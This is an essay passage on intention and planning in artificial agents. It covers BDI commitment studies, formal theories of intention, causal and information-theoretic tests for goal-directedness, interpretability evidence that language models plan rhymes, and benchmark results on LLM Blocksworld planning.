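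*Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, by Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, illustrates the difference between blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment with Milou, a robot that collects potato crisps from rooms A and B and takes them to a laboratory. On the way to A, Milou finds the main door closed. A blindly committed robot that knew only this door would circle outside it forever. A single-minded robot would leave if it believed there was no way in. If the factory cancelled the test, an open-minded robot could stop, but a single-minded one would still deliver the crisps.

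In a simulated run, Milou's behaviour was subtler. Room A had a second door at the end of a cluttered corridor. The navigation program scored how adequate its current plan was, from 0 to 1. The closed door brought the score down to 0, and the new route through the corridor raised it only to 0.2. This low score prompted the deliberation program to send the robot to B first. Room A was still reachable, and the robot still needed the crisps from it. Milou gave up the intention of going to A *first* but kept the larger intention behind it. So it makes little sense to ask how committed a robot is without specifying which intention.

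Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured how commitment to plans affects an agent's performance. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and later vanish. Agents controlled by PRS scored points by reaching holes before they vanished. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, cautious agents reconsidered after every step, and others fell in between.

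The experimenters varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's own speed, and how much time the agent lost making each plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the total score available, which let them compare runs with different numbers of holes. All agents became less effective as the world sped up. In slow worlds, bold agents did better because cautious ones kept spending time on new plans that were much the same as the old ones. In fast worlds, cautious agents tended to do better if planning was quick, since a bold agent would keep walking towards a hole that had already gone. When planning took longer, the advantage shifted back towards bold agents.

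Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that carried on with their plans but reconsidered when a particular event occurred, such as the disappearance of the target hole. These agents recovered much of the performance that purely bold agents lost. The filter override was meant to do roughly the same thing. I think this is the study's most useful result, because an agent that reconsiders on a fixed schedule spends time doing so even when nothing is happening.

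Parsons and colleagues say that most work on reconsideration uses settings much simpler than a real factory, such as a grid with a few holes. In less tidy tasks, it is also harder to list in advance the events that should trigger reconsideration. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, by Cariani, argues that existing rules are either too specific to one task or require too much computation. He proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever an incompatible prospect is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. Rosie, for example, might look only at the price of the parts. The robot would then reconsider on finding the contrast turned off, but would not compare every spare tube in the building.

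None of this establishes when it is rational for a person to change her mind. A policy that scores well over a thousand runs will sometimes give a bad result in a particular run. In a later article on the stability of intention, Bratman defended only a limited role for such long-run reasoning in a theory of human rationality, but conjectured that it could have a larger role in the design of artificial planners.

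### The dentist

A patient goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt. She intends the filling but not the pain, so a theory is wrong if it implies that agents intend everything they expect from their actions.

Bratman's three roles explain the difference. She doesn't have to work out how to bring about the pain, and if the dentist is gentle she won't look for another way to get hurt. The pain also doesn't rule out any other options, so she can accept an anaesthetic without conflicting with her plan. The filling does play these roles, so if the first dentist is ill, she finds another. Shakey's executor treated side effects in a similar way, since it didn't check for effects that weren't required by a later step or by any part of the goal.

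The case is harder to handle in formal logic. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) represents an agent's beliefs by the possible courses of events that fit them. The agent chooses some of these, and whatever holds in all the chosen ones counts as a goal. If the patient's goal is to get the filling and she believes that fillings always hurt, then every course of events she chooses includes pain, so the pain also counts as a goal in this weak sense.

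Cohen and Levesque avoid the conclusion that she intends it by requiring persistence. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if

- she believes that *p* is not true now,
- she has the goal that *p* be true later, and
- she won't drop this goal until she believes either that *p* is true or that it never will be.

An intention is a persistent goal of having done something, with the added condition that the agent believes she is about to do it when she does. The persistence requirement is close to single-minded commitment. (A more flexible version also lets the agent drop the goal when her reason for it lapses.)

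Suppose that in the waiting room the patient reads about an anaesthetic. She now considers it possible to have the filling without pain, and she can choose a future in which that happens. Pain stops being a goal, even though she believes neither that she has already felt it nor that she never will. That breaks the third condition, so the pain was never a persistent goal. She would still want the filling if she learned that the dentist might cancel.

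The solution works only if she can stop believing that fillings hurt. If she will always believe it, the pain stays a goal for as long as the filling does, and the logic can count it as a persistent goal. That seems wrong to me, because a stubborn belief about dentistry doesn't make someone intend to suffer. In a logic published in 1991, Rao and Georgeff avoided this problem by giving intentions their own set of possible worlds. This set can include a world where the filling is painless, even if the agent believes that painless fillings don't exist.

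### McDermott's warning

So far, "intention" has been the researchers' own name for something in a computer's memory. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked programmers for giving parts of their programs flattering names. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. He also thought the General Problem Solver, the program from which STRIPS took its search strategy, should have had a duller name that described how it searched.

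His warning predates PRS by a decade, but it applies here too. Renaming the process stack G0034 would not change how the robot moves. A functionalist would answer, as with Shakey's symbols, that if the stack holds intentions, it does so because of its role, not its label.

That answer depends on how well one describes the role. A print queue never poses a problem about means, since nothing in it starts a search for another printer when the first one breaks. Yet it might seem to fit a description that mentions only persistence and the exclusion of incompatible options, because it holds jobs until they are finished and doesn't let two documents print at once.

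G0034, the intention stack, does better. An item on it persists, because Georgeff and Lansky built PRS to carry on with its existing intentions unless a new fact or request activates another procedure. The interpreter also searches for means to achieve the item's unfinished subgoals. The stack fits the third role less well. Bratman's filter would keep most incompatible options from being considered at all, but in PRS two incompatible tasks can both become active, and a procedure then ranks them if the programmers have supplied a suitable one. I think the stack has earned most of its name. McDermott's challenge remains useful because meeting it requires checking what the stack does instead of relying on what it is called.

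### What language-model agents reuse

According to Swarup (2025), Bratman's theory is the one multi-agent systems researchers most commonly accept, and the BDI model is its computational form. The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 mostly come from a different tradition, but their builders have arrived at several of the same parts as PRS, whether or not they had it in mind.

The clearest parallel is with the procedure library. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced "skills" for its Claude models. A skill is a folder containing a name, a short description, instructions and sometimes code. The agent starts with only the names and descriptions, and loads a skill's full instructions when a task seems to match it. In PRS terms, the description is the condition and the instructions are the body. But PRS matches a logical condition against a database, whereas the language model judges whether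 an English description fits the task, and it can miss a skill it should have used.

In 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, kept a task list with each item marked as pending, in progress or completed. The list resembles the process stack in PRS and can also hold partial plans, since an entry such as "fix the failing tests" leaves the method to be decided later. The model can revise the list after seeing the result of an action, much as new beliefs in PRS can activate new procedures.

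These agents lack, at least as a separate component, the part that Bratman and colleagues cared about most, which filters out incompatible options and determines when an interruption should be considered. A task list is only text and can't do either by itself. The agent sticks to the list because the model, given the list and everything else in its input, tends to produce the next step on it. The user's latest message may have the same effect as an override, or it may distract the agent. Swarup finds another gap in the BDI model itself, which doesn't monitor the agent's own effectiveness, so an agent could go on replanning while every plan failed. A language-model agent can likewise keep repeating failed commands unless someone has set a limit on the number of steps.

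At the Montreal symposium, one panel discussed whether terms such as intentionality and deliberation carry over to BDI systems and language-model agents. According to Facal, Anandi Hattiangadi answered that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that behaving as if they did is not enough. Her claim is about the model, so a task list can't settle it. It is easier to test whether the list works as an intention for the whole agent. An experimenter can delete an item halfway through a job and see whether the agent still does it, or offer an attractive alternative and see whether the agent switches to it. If deleting the item changes nothing, the list was only a report, and a neutral label such as G0034 would suit it better than "intention".

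## A mouse in a grid: testing whether a system has goals

Shakey's goal is easy to find because its programmers stored it as a formula, and anyone with access to PRS can print its stack. Most systems don't have labelled parts like these. A trained neural network, for example, is a very long list of numbers, none of which is labelled as a goal. Several groups of researchers have therefore looked for tests based on what a system does and how its behaviour changes when someone alters its surroundings.

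### The intentional stance

Most of these tests are based on Dennett's view that beliefs and goals are things we ascribe in order to predict behavior. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he says we first treat the thing as a rational agent, then work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever furthers those goals in light of those beliefs. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to save its queen. She could in principle make the same prediction from the program's design (the design stance) or from the voltages in the chips (the physical stance), but she would run out of time in the game.

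Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and goals if this strategy predicts its behavior well. Many internalists treat the strategy's success only as evidence about the system's internal states.

Almost anything can be described as having goals, so such a description is useful only when it is simpler than a mechanical one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works through three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" leaves the parabola unexplained. The thermostat is again a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a go-playing program, the goal description is much simpler. A mechanical description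 would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at go takes one line to state.

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation with Bayes' rule. Their observer has two stocks of hypotheses about a system. A device hypothesis maps inputs to outputs, while an agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts actions that mostly serve it. If the observer starts out undecided, then

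P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + B)

where A is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, and B is the same for the device hypotheses. With made-up values of 0.003 for A and 0.001 for B, the system is an agent with probability 0.75.

The test case is a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and may occasionally switch to another. Under the device hypotheses, its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it determine its next move, as in a wall-following machine. The definition is "relative" because whether the triangle counts as an agent depends on what the observer already knows and how much the observer can compute.

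### Cheese on the ice

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does exactly what something that wanted to stop the water would do. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example against tests that consider only what a system actually does. They propose to ask what it *would* do. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not grow. An agent, on their definition, is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. (A policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions, given what it observes.)

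They illustrate the definition with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The example has three variables:

- D is the mouse's decision to go left or right.
- X is the square where it ends up. There is ice on the floor, so X matches D with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side.
- U is the mouse's utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

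The causal graph is D → X → U. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of getting the cheese is therefore pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if the mouse goes left. A mouse that wants cheese will go right, but so will a mouse that always goes right.

To tell them apart, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node in the graph, called its mechanism, which stands for the rule that sets the variable's value. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese's usual location q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. An experimenter changes p or q, and if the policy changes in response, she draws an arrow from the mechanism she changed to the mechanism of D. She keeps the new setting for many trials so that the mouse can learn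 about it. She would learn nothing about the mouse's policy from changing a single trial, because the mouse couldn't have foreseen the change.

The table compares an adaptive mouse with a fixed one that always goes right. The fixed mouse and the value p = 0.2 are made up for the comparison. At p = 0.2, the ice is so slick that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

| p | q | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Adaptive mouse | Fixed mouse |
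| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right (0.70) | Right (0.70) |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left (0.70) | Right (0.30) |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Left (0.74) | Right (0.26) |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | Right (0.74) | Right (0.74) |

Both mice behave identically under the original settings. They also behave identically when the experimenter changes both settings at once, because the changes cancel out. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* therefore changes one mechanism at a time and holds the others fixed.

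A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. The experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. If it keeps adapting to reach the right-hand square, being in that square is one of its goals.

The test resembles Peacocke's requirement that an agent's movements vary with the content of its intention, but the experimenter doesn't need to know where the intention is or whether there is one. This makes it useful for systems whose internal workings nobody can interpret. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a program that recommends content, and ask whether the program is trying to change its users' opinions. An earlier analysis had concluded that it wasn't if its designers rewarded it for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But if the designers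 build that model from past click data, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and therefore the program's policy. On the causal test, the program is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

### Thermostats and frozen networks

Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, so it fails the causal test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn from reward. The program's policy is frozen when training stops and won't adapt to a new environment, so they count the training process as the agent, but usually not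 the trained policy on its own.

They regard this as an insight, because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. The argument is more convincing for training than for the thermostat. The thermostat's designers would pass the test on their own, so testing them together with it shows little about the thermostat. A training process, however, adjusts a network to new consequences without anyone deciding on each adjustment.

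Language-model agents are harder to classify. Their weights are usually frozen while they work, but an agent told in a message that the delete command now only archives files may start using the command more freely. This could be described as a change of policy or as the same policy responding to a new observation. *Discovering Agents* separates policies from observations in its diagrams, but a person still has to decide which is which. This matters in practice because other researchers have begun to build on the paper's definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, bases its notion of "functional agency" on it.

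### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that the causal test doesn't settle what counts as a mechanism. The cheese's location can be drawn as a mechanism or as an ordinary variable that the mouse sees. The two graphs describe essentially the same situation, but the procedure finds an agent only in the version with mechanisms. (Two of the coauthors, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, had worked on the causal test.) They also wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes or no, and went back to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing if it predicts behaviour.

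Their mouse has no ice to deal with. It sees the cheese on its left or right, with equal chances, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. How well does the hypothesis that it wants the cheese predict this? A perfectly competent mouse would go to the cheese every time, but a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. So for each level of success that is possible, they take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name of their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse than a blind guess does:

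MEG(π) = max over m in M of E_π [ Σ ( log m(D | Pa) − log (1/n) ) ]

- π is the policy the system actually follows.
- M is the set of maximum-entropy policies for a given utility function, and m is one of them.
- D is a decision, and Pa is what the system observes when making it.
- m(D | Pa) is the probability that m gives to that decision after that observation.
- n is the number of options, so 1/n is the probability of a blind guess.
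- Σ adds up the terms for all of the system's decisions.
- E_π is the average over the situations and choices that come up when the system follows π.

Let the utility be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The candidate policies then move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β is a number expressing how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, the mouse's actual rate. The average log probability of its choices is

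0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

in natural logarithms. A blind guess between two options gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.19, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and so does one that always turns left, since it reaches the cheese only half the time. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, though they note that the score could be made negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

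Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, because a longer task gives more chances to see evidence of a goal.

They also tried the measure on a program crossing a windy grid towards a goal square while avoiding a cliff. The more often it acted at random, the lower it scored. They then widened the goal from one square to four and measured the best possible policy for each width. The score for the rewarded goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fit the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The program always went to the nearest part of the wide goal its designers had rewarded, so its behaviour matched that of a program whose goal was only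 those squares.

### What the scores leave out

MEG can't distinguish the two mice on the ice with the original settings and the cheese out of sight, because both go right every time and score 0.69. It repeats the mistake about the rock in the pipe, because it covers only the conditions in which someone has observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that computing the score across interventions might help. It would help here if the cheese were usually on the right in half the trials and usually on the left in the other half, and a signal indicated which side. An adaptive mouse that learned the signal would still score 0.69, while the fixed mouse would drop to 0.

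The choice of variables is a harder problem to solve. If the goal can be a function of the system's own actions, any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed, because there is always a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it prints. A system may also have a goal that the experimenter didn't think to measure, so a low score doesn't show that it has no goals.

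The causal test has the same weakness. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of her model and keeps the mouse's position, the test will lead her to conclude that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the variables in the model, which they call a frame.

### Abel and colleagues on frames

The central claim of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) is that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices that the system itself doesn't settle. Abel and colleagues borrow four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), and argue that each requires such a choice.

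An agent needs a boundary, but it can often plausibly be drawn in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For a learning program, one could draw the boundary around the entire neural network or only its last few layers, and treat everything outside it as environment. This choice can change quantities such as the program's best policy.

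An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. A causal model can represent this difference, but whether a system counts as the source depends on which variables the model includes.

The requirement that an agent have goals is too easy to satisfy. A broken thermostat stuck at 20° could count as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could count as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction.

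Adaptation raises the same problem as the language-model agent did. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency as a whole depends on the frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

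The examples show that an observer has to choose something. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, a much stronger claim that the examples support less well. The rock's supposed goal of seeming like a rock predicts nothing a geologist doesn't already know, so a frame that includes it is worse. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames. A quantity can also depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and people can be wrong about both.

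### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025), Kagan, Earp and colleagues reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. They also consider behaviour an unreliable guide to agency, because the best poker player may lose with bad cards, and two systems that behave alike may work differently inside. Instead, they sort systems into three classes by how they transform their input I into their output R.

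| Class | Rule | How it works | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | The output is the input multiplied by a gain α, plus noise ε; there is no memory | Simple reflexes; on/off thermostats |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | A fixed transformation T reshapes the input and can draw on stored states | Ideal memristors; bang-bang thermostats |
| III | R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t), with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)) | An updating rule G changes the transformation after each output | Biological neural networks; memristors that adjust their own sensitivity |

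A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage it has received in the past. In a simulation, Kagan and colleagues fed a regular wave into an ideal memristor and plotted current against voltage. The plot traced the same loop repeatedly, which indicates memory with a fixed rule. For a memristor with slowly changing variables that adjust its sensitivity, the loop drifted because the relation between input and output was changing.

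They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, and that many of these won't be. The second claim is needed because the adjustable memristor, which is only an electrical component, is in Class III. So the proposal can only rule out candidates for agency.

Even a system's class may depend on the observer's frame. The adjustable memristor's slow variables obey fixed equations, so if the observer counts them among its stored states, the whole device follows a single unchanging rule and belongs in Class II. The same reasoning applies to any Class III system, because G never changes. The class therefore depends on what the observer counts as a state and what as part of the rule, much like the choice that Abel and colleagues described for adaptation. The thermostats in the table have a similar problem. "Bang-bang" is engineers' jargon for on/off control, and a thermostat that starts heating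 at 19° and stops at 21° has to keep track of whether the heating is on, so it has a memory if the model includes the state of the switch.

### Can internalism survive this?

If the observer draws a system's boundary, the observer also seems to decide what is inside it, and so whether an internalist will find an agent there.

This is less of a problem in simple cases, where the choice of boundary only determines which system the question is about. Shakey's vehicle contained no plan, but the vehicle together with its two computers did. An internalist can similarly say that a network alone has no lasting task, while the network together with its stored notes has one. Once someone has specified the system, the observer does not decide whether it contains a state that represents an outcome and guides its actions.

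It is harder still to tell how many agents a system contains and what goal each one has. In a common design for learning from reward, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" picks the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues apply their test to this design and find two agents, an actor whose goal is to follow the critic's advice and a critic whose goal is to make accurate predictions. In a coarser model of the same system, they find a single agent whose goal is to get reward. They consider both descriptions accurate. In another of their examples, the test identifies a person and a robot that share a goal as one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error to fix, but fixing it will require some principle for telling agents apart.

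Always choosing the smallest system that passes would leave out the combined system of actor and critic, which is the only one of the three that pursues reward. The same rule would work for the thermostat, where it would sensibly leave out the designers.

So internalism is still viable, but as a theory about systems whose boundaries someone has already drawn. It has no principle for drawing them, whereas enactive theorists claim to have one, since a living cell produces its own boundary. Internalists can still look inside the boundary they have chosen. MacDermott and colleagues expect that reverse-engineering a network could reveal which variables its goals concern, and that the findings would hold up better in new conditions than a score for its behaviour. In 2024 they considered that research still in its infancy, but others have since traced what look like plans inside a language model.

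## Rhyme planning in a language model: evidence of internal plans

Rhyming couplets offer a simple way to look for plans inside a language model. The model produces text one token at a time, so it might write most of the second line without preparing a rhyme, then end on a word that happens to fit. Or a representation of the rhyme word might be active before the line begins and influence the words that lead up to it. Both processes could produce the same line, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

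In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They expected the model to improvise its rhymes but found evidence that it planned them.

### Features and interventions

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which successive layers of the network revise. Individual neurons typically respond to many unrelated things, so researchers can't learn much by examining them one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the first one's neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or rhyming sound. Researchers label each feature by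 interpreting the passages that activate it.

Researchers intervene on a model by suppressing an active feature, or injecting one that would otherwise be inactive, while the model is running. They then let the rest of the computation continue. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model because the second network only approximates it. The method resembles the experiments on the mouse in a grid, except that the experimenter changes something inside the system rather than in its surroundings.

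### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model to write a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They worked back from the last word and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both.

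When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines that ended in the other candidate, "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both candidates and injected one for "green" at each position in the text in turn. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable.

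In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with the silver moon casting its gentle light, and the model's own second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", the moon illuminated the path of a lone white rabbit. In both versions, the line makes sense as a whole, as one would expect if the injected word had influenced more than the ending. (One of the published successes for "rabbit" actually ends in "hare", so the feature may carry something about the animal as well as the word.)

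This is the kind of evidence an internalist wants, because a state inside the system represents an outcome and helps bring it about, and changing the state's content changes the steps toward that outcome. In Bratman's terms, the state leads to a choice of means. But the "rabbit" state looks more like a leading option than a settled intention. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so the model hadn't yet selected one, and the experiment doesn't show that either word would have resisted reconsideration halfway through the line.

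The features aren't used only for planning, either. The "green" feature is active wherever the word appears, even when misspelled. Lindsey and colleagues call it a planning feature because of when it is active and what it does then, which is the sort of justification McDermott demanded.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their second network missed the features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. We can't tell which from the 70% figure, because it measures how the model responds to a word the researchers injected. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published cases from these successes. So the couplet shows that one model can plan in this way, but not how often it does so or whether it makes plans longer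 than a line.

### Looking for the same plan in other models

Anthropic owns the network and its features, and as of September 2026 nobody outside the company had checked the whole experiment. Other researchers have looked for similar planning in models whose weights anyone can download.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a strict standard for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a later word (forward planning) and also to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Predicting a future word from the model's activity isn't enough. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a researcher could probably predict many of its later numbers, but counting requires no plan.

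The study's simplest test used unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to produce "an" rather than "a" if its next word will be "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. Suppressing its "accountant" features made it worse at choosing "an", and amplifying such features where models had failed made them better at it.

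The results for couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. (Without interference, these models rhymed only about 60% of the time.) But the wording of the new second lines suited the new rhyme no better than the old wording did, so the models had planned forward but done little backward planning.

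Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference, slightly magnified, to the model's activity as it ran. This changed the rhyme in every model. To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" was built around its rhyme, the model should tend to supply "trick" even without the first line, which contained "brick". All the models restored the right rhyme more often than chance.

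These findings conflict less than they appear to. A model could pass the fill-in test by preparing only the last few words of the line. Maar and colleagues found that, in one model, the parts carrying the rhyme mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found some features that set up short phrases such as "in the night". So the common ability may be to prepare a phrase, whereas the planned word "rabbit" seems to have influenced most of a line.

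Where in the text an intervention works also matters. Changing a model's activity at the last word of the first line may change only the sound the model later retrieves when it produces a rhyme, which requires no plan. The line break has no sound, so a rhyme that depends on the activity there is better evidence of a plan. In the tests by Maar and colleagues, intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two models from Google.

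Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same contrast with a different method. In the largest model of each of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme switched in up to 63% of cases, although this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, which indicates that they had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it.

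In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) stress-tested four small models and found no plan at the line break. Injecting a word there usually made it the *first* word of the next line. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the original result extends rather than a refutation, since the models were much smaller and the features were found by a different method.

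Planning at the line break therefore seems uncommon, and size alone doesn't explain which models do it. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 seems to, but the 70-billion-parameter model doesn't.

### Longer plans: stacking blocks

The rhyme word comes only about eight tokens after the line break. To test whether language models can make longer plans, researchers often use Blocksworld, a task in which a hand moves one block at a time until the stacks match a goal. The formal language for describing such tasks still uses preconditions and effects, as STRIPS did, and a prompt in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) lists "strips" as a requirement.

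That prompt includes a small problem. Block b1 sits on b4, which sits on b2, while b3 stands alone on the table. The goal puts b2 on b1, and b4 on b3. One solution takes six actions:

1. Lift b1 off b4.
2. Put b1 on the table.
3. Lift b4 off b2.
4. Stack b4 on b3.
5. Pick up b2.
6. Stack b2 on b1.

The goal doesn't mention the table, but b1 has to go there first because it is in the way.

In 2022 and 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University published a series of results showing that early language models were bad at planning. GPT-4, the best model in their main 2023 study, solved about 12% of problems on average across several kinds of task. It did even worse on Blocksworld when they disguised the names of the actions and relations. They concluded that the models were matching familiar patterns rather than planning.

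Those figures are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They later extended the paper to early 2026 models. The models had no access to tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For the disguised versions of the problems, they replaced every name with a random string.

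| System | Problems solved, ordinary names | Problems solved, disguised names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Disguising the names makes no difference to a conventional planner, just as Shakey would have moved the same way if its programmers had replaced BOX with random letters. It does affect the language models, but much less than it used to. On Blocksworld alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 ordinary problems and 31 disguised ones.

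Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld despite the disguised names, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training data. But on the four kinds of problem it never recognised, it solved only one to four fewer problems of each kind when the names were disguised. Pattern matching on familiar words can't explain most of that performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved only 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31, and language models use far more computation.

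Kambhampati argued that a system that spends the same time on every word can't be reasoning through a problem. Newer models avoid this limitation by writing out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them take more steps on harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement.

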